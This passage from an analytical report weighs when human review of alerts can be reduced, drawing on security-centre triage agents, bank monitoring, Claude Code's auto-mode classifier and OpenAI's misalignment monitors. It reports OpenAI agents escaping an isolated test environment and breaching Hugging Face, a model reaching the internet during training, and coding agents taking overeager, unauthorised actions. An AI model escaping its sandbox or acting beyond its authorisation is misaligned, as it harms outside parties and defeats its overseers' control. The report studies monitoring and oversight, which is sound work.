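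Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a second scenario with 337 alerts. Twenty came from an attack that also involved password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of these and escalated 2 harmless alerts. The alert it missed was about a web address that appeared only once in the attacker's scan. The Strategist searched for that exact address and found only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted the result. One miss in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. Both scenarios come from the same collection of recorded data.

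Attack alerts are far rarer in a working centre than in either test. In the centre that Yang and colleagues measured, about 1 alert in 10,000 came from a real attack. AIDA escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts in the main test. At that rate, analysts would receive about 117 harmless alerts for each one from a real attack. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem, although reading 118 alerts is much less work than reading 10,000.

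AIDA's performance also depends on the language model it uses. It did as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as it had with GPT-4.1, but it missed more than 90% of the attack alerts with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size to Qwen3.5 9B.

Other tests show that results depend on the task. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed 14 of 475 real threats but escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27%. At that rate, a centre that receives 10,000 mostly harmless alerts a day would still have to review about 2,700. Wei and colleagues report that their system of cooperating agents reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but their results table does not give the share of real incidents the system missed.

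*CT0* (2026) used data related to ALERT-BENCH's to test a model that ranked alerts without investigating them. The model was given only the rule behind each group of alerts and a rough count. With time to review a quarter of the groups, analysts following the model's ranking would have seen 6.0% of the groups linked to an attack. They would have seen about 25% by choosing at random, and 42.4% by starting with the groups that had the most alerts. Any test of a language model for triage should therefore include such simple rules for comparison.

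### A system that learned from analysts

AACT predicts what Sophos's analysts would do with a new alert from what they did with similar ones, and does not use a language model to investigate it. For each type of alert, the system calculates the share that analysts chose to investigate over the past day, week and month, for the customer concerned and across all customers. It makes similar calculations for each user account, computer or address named in the alert, and records how long ago the same type last appeared. If the resulting score is low enough, AACT closes the alert before it reaches the queue.

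This gives AACT local information that the benchmark agents lacked. If a customer's own security scanner sets off the same alert every night and analysts always close it, the system learns to close it too. If analysts begin investigating alerts about a particular account, the score for other alerts about that account rises without anyone retraining the model.

Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36% in live use. This term usually means the share of alerts needing investigation that were wrongly closed. If it does here, and if analysts would have investigated 13.5% of the 3.1 million alerts, as in the earlier period, then about 5,700 alerts were wrongly closed in six months, or 31 a day. The number of missed incidents would probably be lower, since each investigation in the earlier data covered about five alerts.

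But the labels introduce a form of verification bias, because they record what analysts decided, which can differ from what happened on the network. Sophos labels an alert benign when an analyst leaves it out of an investigation. If the analyst has overlooked an attack, the label is wrong, and a system that closes the same kind of alert is scored as correct.

The size of the error depends on how good the analysts are. *SIR-Bench* puts the typical detection rate of experienced analysts under time pressure at 85% to 90%. Suppose that 1,000 alerts are real and analysts recognise 900 of them. A system that keeps 98.64% of those 900 and closes the 100 that analysts would have overlooked passes 888 on for review. It misses 11.2% of the real alerts, although its measured miss rate is 1.36%. The analysts alone would have missed 10%, so the system adds only 1.2 percentage points, but it also removes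 the chance that another analyst will later notice the kinds of attack that were overlooked.

New kinds of attack are a particular concern because there are no past decisions to learn from. When a type of alert has never appeared, AACT sets that type's past investigation share to zero, the same value it gives a type that analysts always close. Other inputs, such as how recently the type appeared and how analysts at other customers handled it, can help the model tell the two apart. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that starting from a prior estimate would be more principled.

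AACT's alerts came from real Sophos customers, but the labels leave out attacks that analysts overlooked. ALERT-BENCH bases its labels on a record of what the attacker did, but its setting is artificial and includes very few kinds of attack. An operator could get some of the advantages of both by running seeded tests on a live network and fully investigating a random sample of the closed alerts.

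### Automatic response compared with human review

A centre can also let software act on an alert, for example by cutting a suspicious computer off from the network. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared this with human review in a simulation containing 73 attack cases. Under the automatic policy, the software isolated the affected account or device if the language model judged the alert malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts that the model judged benign and sent the rest to a person.

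| | Human reviews every alert | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic policy was three times as fast and used a twelfth as many reviews, but it contained just over half as many attacks. It took 16 actions a day, of which 2 were against harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an emergency. A stricter version, which required 95% confidence, took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were against harmless activity.

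Only 39 of the 73 cases had raised an alert, so neither policy could have contained the other 34. Of those 39, human review contained 82% and automatic response 44%. The automatic policy's shorter median time covers only the attacks it contained, so it leaves out attacks whose alerts the model had closed as benign.

The figures for human review may be optimistic, because Canale gave the simulated reviewer a realistic delay but states no error rate, while the language model's verdicts included its real mistakes. A tired analyst working through 76 alerts a day would also miss some attacks. Still, the comparison suggests that automatic action suits cases where a few minutes matter and a mistaken action does little damage.

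### When more review lowers detection

Human review can make detection worse if reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts that software would otherwise have acted on. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, describe this with a simple model. Let P be the probability that the monitors detect an attack, p the share of alerts that analysts review, and d the share of real attacks that analysts recognise when they review them. The probability that the centre acts on an attack is then

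P × [p × d + (1 − p)].

The (1 − p) term means that software acts on every alert that nobody reviews. With P at 98.4% and d at 90%, reviewing 12% of alerts gives a final detection rate of 97.1%. Reviewing all of them lowers it to 88.5%, because analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they review. But full review also reduces the probability of acting on harmless activity from 12.6% to 0.7%.

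Aljumaily and colleagues chose values for these inputs that they considered realistic, but did not fit them to data from a working centre. They also treat analysts' accuracy as constant, although reviewing more alerts might tire analysts and make them less accurate.

The conclusion also depends on what happens to unreviewed alerts. A filter like AACT closes them instead of acting on them, which removes the (1 − p) term and leaves P × p × d. The table compares the two cases, assuming the centre picks alerts for review at random.

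| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection if software acts on the rest | Detection if software closes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Detection rises with each additional alert that analysts review when software closes the rest. A good filter would do much better than the figures in the last column, because it would send the most suspicious alerts to analysts first. But the model's first result does not justify closing alerts without review.

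More generally, if the automatic process correctly acts on a share r of the real attacks that analysts do not review, the formula becomes P × [p × d + (1 − p) × r], and more review raises detection whenever d is greater than r. In Canale's simulation, these shares were roughly 82% for human review and 44% for the automatic policy, so more attacks would have been contained if analysts had reviewed more alerts. An operator therefore needs to measure both shares on the same attacks before deciding how many reviewers it can do without.

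## AI agents: automated checks in place of approval prompts

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so developers initially made their agents ask the user for permission before acting. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, began using a classifier by default for most of these approvals. Anthropic also tested the classifier and people on the same dangerous commands. The simulation of automatic response in security centres gave no error rate for its human reviewer, so it lacked such a comparison.

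### Why the prompts went

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* identifies approval fatigue as a problem. People who have to approve many commands stop paying close attention to them. Users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users do object to some things, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

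Many users had also turned off prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that asks for no permission, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An isolated environment, or sandbox, would protect them better, but someone has to configure it for each new tool, and tasks that need network access break the isolation.

Auto mode allows some actions without consulting the classifier, such as reading files or editing those inside the project. Most other actions are checked by the classifier, which is a language model, before they run. Its fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user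 has to step in.

### What the miss rate rests on

Anthropic's first account gives results for three test sets. In the "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by deleting shared copies of code when asked to tidy up.

| Test set | Source | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | Anthropic employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
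| Overeager actions | Real sessions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Attempts to send data outside | Synthetic | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage filters alerts from the first-stage detector. It cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also dismisses about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Users have to answer prompts again once an agent reaches the limit of 20 blocks. With the filter, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions on average, rather than about 235.

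The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%, so the classifier could be missing anywhere from one in twelve such actions to nearly one in three. The interval for the synthetic set is much narrower, from 4.3% to 7.3%, but that set contains only invented attempts at one kind of harm.

The 52 cases also have a form of verification bias, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set leaves out dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed afterwards. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people overlook, its true miss rate is higher than 17%, and the interval does not allow for this.

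A test outside Anthropic produced very different figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as restarting a service or cancelling a task. The testers varied how specific the request was, how much a mistake could affect and how risky the job was. Another language model, with some human checking, labelled the agent's 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions labelled risky (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 labelled harmless (20%).

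The 81% and 17% figures both depend on the mix of cases and on who decided which actions were risky, just as the Epic sepsis model's accuracy depended on the hospital and the definition of sepsis. The scenarios behind the 81% figure deliberately included vague requests, so it is not an estimate for ordinary work. A company that wants agents to restart its services should test the classifier on its own requests.

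Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo withheld a second set for the retest. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the second set, which Anthropic could not have used for tuning, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

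Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The classifier therefore had almost nothing left to catch, so the test provides little evidence of how well it works.

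### People and the classifier on the same commands

For the direct comparison, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The following breakdown is inferred from the published totals.

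| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the classifier's 89% to only 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands it allowed.

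A person who sees fewer prompts might do better. Testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that came after 50 or more prompts and about 17% of those that came early in a session, though even 17% is poor for a safeguard. This pattern fits both the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect, since each tester saw only one dangerous command.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, so 13.6% could understate how often people catch dangerous commands in practice. The commands in the test were also clearly dangerous, whereas overeager actions can look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. Anthropic did not test how often people would catch those actions.

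Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions. With no check, all 100 go ahead. With approval prompts, about 86 go ahead if users behave like the testers. The classifier would let through about 11 if the actions resembled the commands in the study, or 17 if they resembled the overeager cases, where the upper end of the interval is 30. This is a large improvement for anyone who approves nearly everything or has switched the prompts off.

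Auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command. Anthropic first described its 17% miss rate as "arguably a regression" for such users. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review changes to important production systems themselves. No one has published a miss rate for careful reviewers, so the size of any loss is unknown.

Data from real use provides some support. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as serious as damage to a production system, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may use auto mode for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety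 systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if serious harm were equally common.

None of these tests is a random audit of allowed actions, like U.S. Bank's sampling below its thresholds. Such an audit would have to be large, because few allowed actions are likely to be dangerous.

### The evaluations OpenAI was not monitoring

A monitor's miss rate covers only the activity that reaches the monitor. In July 2026, during internal evaluations of its models' hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI runs misalignment monitors, which look for agents that deceive people, act without authorisation or manipulate a test, but it later acknowledged that they were not running on those evaluations, according to Diario TI (2026).

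OpenAI's gap resembles the one at TD Bank, where most transactions never entered the monitoring system. It was especially risky because it occurred in an evaluation of hacking ability, which gives a model reason to attempt the behaviour that a monitor should catch.

Other tools did raise alerts. On 27 June a security tool reported suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the agents, but the people on call decided the evaluation could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and an internal OpenAI tool raised an alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

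OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a much larger system. For models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI also monitors all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and most work by somewhat less capable models.

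### A random 5% of unflagged activity

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the system's several layers. Simple classifiers called activation probes first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A language model then reviews what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines the cases that still look suspicious. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the agent's records with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

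OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go to the reviewing model.

The sample can measure how often the probes miss something, since each miss in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged activity. It offers little protection against a single event. If the probes missed one serious incident contained in a single item, the sample would have a 5% chance of including it. With 10 such incidents, the chance of including at least one would be 40%, and it would take 59 to reach 95%.

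Human investigators reviewed the samples at U.S. Bank, but a language model is the first to review OpenAI's 5% sample, so people would have to read part of it themselves to find out what the model overlooks. OpenAI has not published how many misses it has found through the sample, and Diario TI notes that the October account gives no numerical detection rates.

### Replaying a known incident

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene. These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI found no published independent validation of them.

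If the new system had raised no alert in this test, OpenAI would have known that the problem remained. But passing is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be, because the developers had expanded the monitoring in response to this one. They already knew which activity to cover and what kind of behaviour the monitors had to recognise, and the next incident may differ in both respects. The replay also covered only one incident, so even a monitor that missed most incidents of this kind could have passed.

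An early alert is useful only if staff act on it. The replay could not show how staff would have responded, and in June they had received a warning and let the evaluation continue. A replay of one incident also does not show how many false alarms the same settings produce in normal work. Diario TI reports that false alarms still prevent OpenAI from alerting staff at all hours for every kind of activity.

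OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an earlier test, in which the company ran a model again in a small set of environments where it had previously misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no counts. It cautioned that the model might not repeat the same actions, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructed environments were imperfect. In such a test, a run without an alert may mean that the monitor missed something or that the model did nothing wrong, so someone has to examine the run to find out.

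A live incident in September provides better evidence because nobody had staged it and a person acted on the alert. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation. However, this was another case of an agent leaving an isolated environment, the kind of behaviour OpenAI had been looking for since July. It is also a single detection, with no count of the incidents the monitors may have missed over the same period.

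## Criteria for reducing human review

An operator deciding whether to end human review of a class of alerts needs to know what reviewers catch there and what they would catch in the same hours elsewhere. In the Manchester smear trial, reading the slides that FocalPoint would have filed without review cost about as much per additional case of disease found as manual reading in general, so moving the readers to other slides would have gained little. At U.S. Bank, up to 80% of the alerts sampled from below some thresholds merited a report, which was a reason to hire more investigators.

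### A rule for dropping a class of alerts

An operator can stop reviewing a class when

K × L < R,

where K is the number of real anomalies that reviewers catch in the class each year, L is the average cost of missing one, and R is the yearly cost of reviewing the class. K should be the upper bound from a random sample.

K excludes real anomalies that reviewers miss, since those get through with or without review. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so ending their review would have lost far fewer catches than the number of dangerous commands suggests. If better working conditions would help reviewers catch more, the operator should estimate K under those conditions before ending review.

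Suppose a security centre receives 200,000 alerts a year about logins from unfamiliar devices. Each takes an analyst three minutes to review and costs $3, so reviewing them all costs $600,000 a year. In a random sample of 60,000 alerts, analysts find two real intrusions. The 95% upper bound on the intrusion rate is about 6.3 per 60,000 alerts, or 21 intrusions a year. If a missed intrusion costs $10,000 on average, stopping review would lose at most about $210,000 a year, which is less than review costs, so the rule favours stopping.

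The analysts may move to other work instead of leaving. If they catch one intrusion per 100 hours in that work, they would catch about 100 in the 10,000 hours, compared with at most 21 among the login alerts.

A rare, very costly miss can reverse the decision. Suppose one in 200 missed intrusions lets an attacker shut down the whole company, at a cost of $5 million. This adds $25,000 to the average cost of a miss and raises the possible loss to $735,000. The two intrusions in the sample could easily both have been minor, so the operator has to estimate the cost of a disaster from other evidence, such as incidents at similar companies.

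The last row of the table shows a class of the same size, made up of alerts about changes to the company's backups, where each missed attack could cost $5 million. Analysts have found no real attacks in a sample of 60,000 of these alerts.

| Class of alert | Most catches per year (K) | Average cost of a miss (L) | K × L | Cost of review (R) | Stop review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | 21 | $10,000 | $210,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
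| Logins, with one miss in 200 costing $5 million | 21 | $35,000 | $735,000 | $600,000 | No |
| Changes to backups | 10 | $5 million | $50 million | $600,000 | No |

A longer record would lower the bound of ten attacks on the backups a year, which may seem implausibly high. If analysts had read every such alert for five years without finding an attack, the bound would still be 0.6 a year and the possible loss $3 million. Reviewing these alerts covers its cost if it stops one attack every eight years.

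The calculation also assumes that the class of alerts has not changed since the operator sampled it. An intruder or money launderer who learns that nobody reads a certain kind of alert has a reason to trigger only that kind, whereas tumours do not change in response to a screening policy.

### Why testing cannot settle the rarest cases

The operator could justify dropping the backup alerts by showing that analysts would catch fewer than one attack in about 1.7 million alerts. That would take a sample of 5 million alerts with no attacks, or 25 years' worth. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

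They considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours, which civil aviation applies to failures that could destroy an aircraft. Suppose that a program has run for t hours without failing and that, before the test, every failure rate seemed equally plausible. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

t / (t + s).

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours give only an even chance of another thousand. To get an even chance of a billion clean hours, engineers would first have to test the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

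Engineers can draw on other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, the developer's record or several separately written versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini argued that none of these closes so large a gap. A proof may rest on a mistaken specification, for example, and the separate versions can fail on the same inputs. They concluded that designers should avoid making safety depend on software being more reliable than anyone can demonstrate.

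Nobody can demonstrate such a low miss rate for a tired analyst either, so this argument does not show that people are safer. It is a better argument for reducing the cost of a miss. If the company kept a separate copy of its backups, a missed attack might cost $100,000 instead of $5 million. The operator would then need to show a miss rate below about one in 33,000, and a sample of 100,000 alerts with no misses, or six months' worth, would be enough.

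### How much people add

Many laws and policies require human oversight on the assumption that people will catch software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some rely on officials to override it, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement, usually without defining the term.

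Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London, for instance, believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override algorithms that assess defendants, but this typically makes decisions worse, such as when judges detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

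He argues that an ineffective reviewer can be worse than none, because the reviewer's presence makes a faulty system look safe. It also shifts the blame from the managers who chose the system to a junior employee with little power over it. He would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. He does not recommend leaving the decisions to software.

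Most of Green's evidence concerns officials who receive advice about one person at a time, which differs from reading a queue of alerts. He also cites a positive result from a study of a child-welfare tool, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

A broader test, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

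When people outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

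The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Humans and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. An alert filter can instead divide the work, leaving some cases to software and others to people. The 2026 update links dividing the work to better results, but the researchers caution that other differences between the experiments may explain this.

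Reviewers who can dismiss alerts may lower detection, as in the security-centre model, but those who can only reopen alerts that the filter has closed cannot lower it, although they may waste time on false alarms. The averages in the meta-analyses therefore do not justify ending an audit of closed alerts.

People may also be most useful for events too new to appear in the experiments. At TD Bank, for example, an employee referred a case of possible human trafficking that the monitoring system had not flagged. To find out how often people catch events that automated monitoring misses, an operator can record how each serious incident was discovered and include unfamiliar cases in its seeded tests.

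Accountability is a separate reason to keep people involved, but people can be accountable without reading every alert. A named manager can be responsible for the decision to stop reviewing a class of alerts, the evidence for that decision and the audit that follows. This also answers Green's objection, because the person who takes the blame has the power to change the system.

### Withdrawing review in stages

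An operator can reduce the risk of a wrong decision by withdrawing review gradually. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, gave banks similar advice (ABA Banking Journal, *Hsu*, 2024). He described banks using AI first for information, then as an assistant, and finally as an agent that acts for them. He said that before each step, a bank should have the right controls in place and know who is accountable.

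For an alert filter, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the filter does | What people review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Records its decisions without affecting the queue | Every alert | The class meets the rule, and the filter passes the seeded anomalies |
| Parallel review | Sorts the live queue | Every alert, without seeing the filter's decision | Misses stay within the bound, and urgent alerts reach people as fast as before |
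| Partial review | Closes alerts in the least costly classes | Half of those closures and every alert in other classes | The larger sample still meets the rule and reveals no new kind of miss |
| Random audit | Closes alerts in every approved class | A random sample of closures from each class, plus seeded tests | None, because the audit continues as long as the filter runs |

Parallel review can reveal practical problems that shadow running cannot, such as a display that puts an urgent alert at the bottom of the screen. In partial review, the operator starts to depend on the filter, but only where a mistake would do limited harm.

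In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) sorted problems in a document-checking system into four levels of severity to decide which needed human review. People had to investigate the top two levels and sample the third, while software handled the fourth. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, this sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automated tracking, a 43-fold reduction in review.

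The researchers also planted errors in some of the documents, but their monitors could not distinguish these documents from clean ones because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the effect of the errors. An operator who judged the trial by workload alone would have counted it as a success, so the table makes passing the seeded-anomaly test a condition for leaving the first stage.

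#### Conditions for restoring review

The operator should write the conditions for restoring review before seeing any results. U.S. Bank's staff could explain away their test results partly because the bank had not committed to acting on them.

Human review of the login alerts is worthwhile if analysts would catch more than one intrusion in about 3,300 alerts. The sample suggested a rate of one in 30,000. Suppose the centre audits 1,000 closed alerts a week and restores full review if it finds two intrusions in any four-week audit period. At the sample's rate, chance alone would restore full review about once in ten years. If the rate rose to one in 3,300, there would be a 71% chance of restoring full review within 12 weeks.

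The centre could shorten the wait with a larger audit, but this one already covers about a quarter of the alerts. For classes where one miss could be disastrous, a single confirmed miss should restore human review while staff investigate. Skipping several audits in a row should also restore review, because the operator then no longer knows how many alerts the filter is wrongly closing.

#### Repeating the validation

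Some changes should send the filter back to shadow running even if the audit has found nothing:

- **The model:** a new version, retraining, or different instructions to a language model.
- **The data:** a new source, a renamed field, or a different group of patients or customers.
- **The settings:** a new threshold, or a rule that mutes repeated alerts.

Suppliers may make some of these changes without involving the operator, so the contract should require them to give notice. The operator can first run the new version on stored cases with known outcomes, as the MASAI researchers plan to do, and then on live alerts. If suppliers release updates faster than the operator can validate them, it can keep the old version for longer or leave more of the work to people.

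### Keeping reviewers who can take over again

A company can restore human review only if it has analysts available to do it. Reviewing the login alerts took about five full-time analysts, while the audit needs 50 hours a week, or little more than one analyst. If the company dismisses the others and the audit then finds a problem, hiring and training replacements may take months. Managers would also be under pressure to dispute the audit's result, as at U.S. Bank.

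Skills can fade even if the staff remain. Green cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and leave people less able to do it. After a filter takes over the routine alerts, analysts see fewer examples of normal activity to compare with unusual activity, and trainees lose the simple cases they would have learned from.

Aljumaily and colleagues describe how this could reinforce itself. In their model, more alerts should go to automatic action as analysts become less accurate, which would leave the analysts with even less practice. They propose this as a research question and did not test it. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues does not settle the question either, because its estimates do not cover skill retention.

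An operator can move the analysts to other alerts and rotate them all through the audit. It can also restore full review of a class for one week a year as a drill, which would take about 190 hours for the login alerts. The drill would test whether the staff could still handle the volume, and seeded cases would test whether they could still recognise an intrusion. The decision rule should include the cost of the drill and any spare staff, since it reduces what the company saves by ending review.

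### What current rules require

American banking guidance, the EU's AI Act and American rules for medical devices all bear on these decisions, but in different ways.

| | US guidance on bank models | EU AI Act, Article 14 | FDA change control plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | AI systems the Act classes as high-risk | AI in medical devices |
| Legal force | Not enforceable | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding on manufacturers that use an authorised plan |
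| Human review | No set amount | People must be able to oversee and override the system | Depends on the device's authorised use |
| Changes | Continued monitoring, with more analysis for a new use | A separate article requires a new assessment after a substantial change | The manufacturer tests planned changes by an agreed method |

#### American banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. Under the new guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. Experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made should challenge the model. U.S. Bank's validation of SearchSpace would not have met that standard.

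The guidance covers statistical models but excludes simple fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents. It might therefore apply to U.S. Bank's unusualness scores but not to some of its Queries. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

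In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and agents. It highlights uses with more serious consequences, such as systems that release fraud holds, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop an action, and having many approvals to handle can make their oversight less effective. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it.

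The OCC's supervisory framework for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general, bases the strength of controls on the possible harm rather than on how advanced the software is. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a simple program that can start payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough when a supplier's updates or new instructions can change how a system behaves.

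#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It does not generally require a person to check each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

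The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The list includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, so many fraud filters may fall outside Article 14.

Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Green's evidence suggests that awareness may not be enough. A provider could comply by giving a reviewer the right information and an override button, yet the reviewer might still miss most of the system's errors. Seeded tests would show whether the reviewer was missing them.

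#### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has allowed it to submit a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test and release them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

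Under the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, first issued in December 2024, changes should stay within the device's intended use. A supplier could therefore plan to retrain software that helps radiologists read mammograms. Using the software to file mammograms without a radiologist reading them would be a different use and would need a new application.

These plans come closest to the written conditions for repeating validation, but they bind the manufacturer, not the hospital. A hospital that changes an alert threshold within the device's authorised settings, or goes from two readers to one, still has to test the effect on its own patients.
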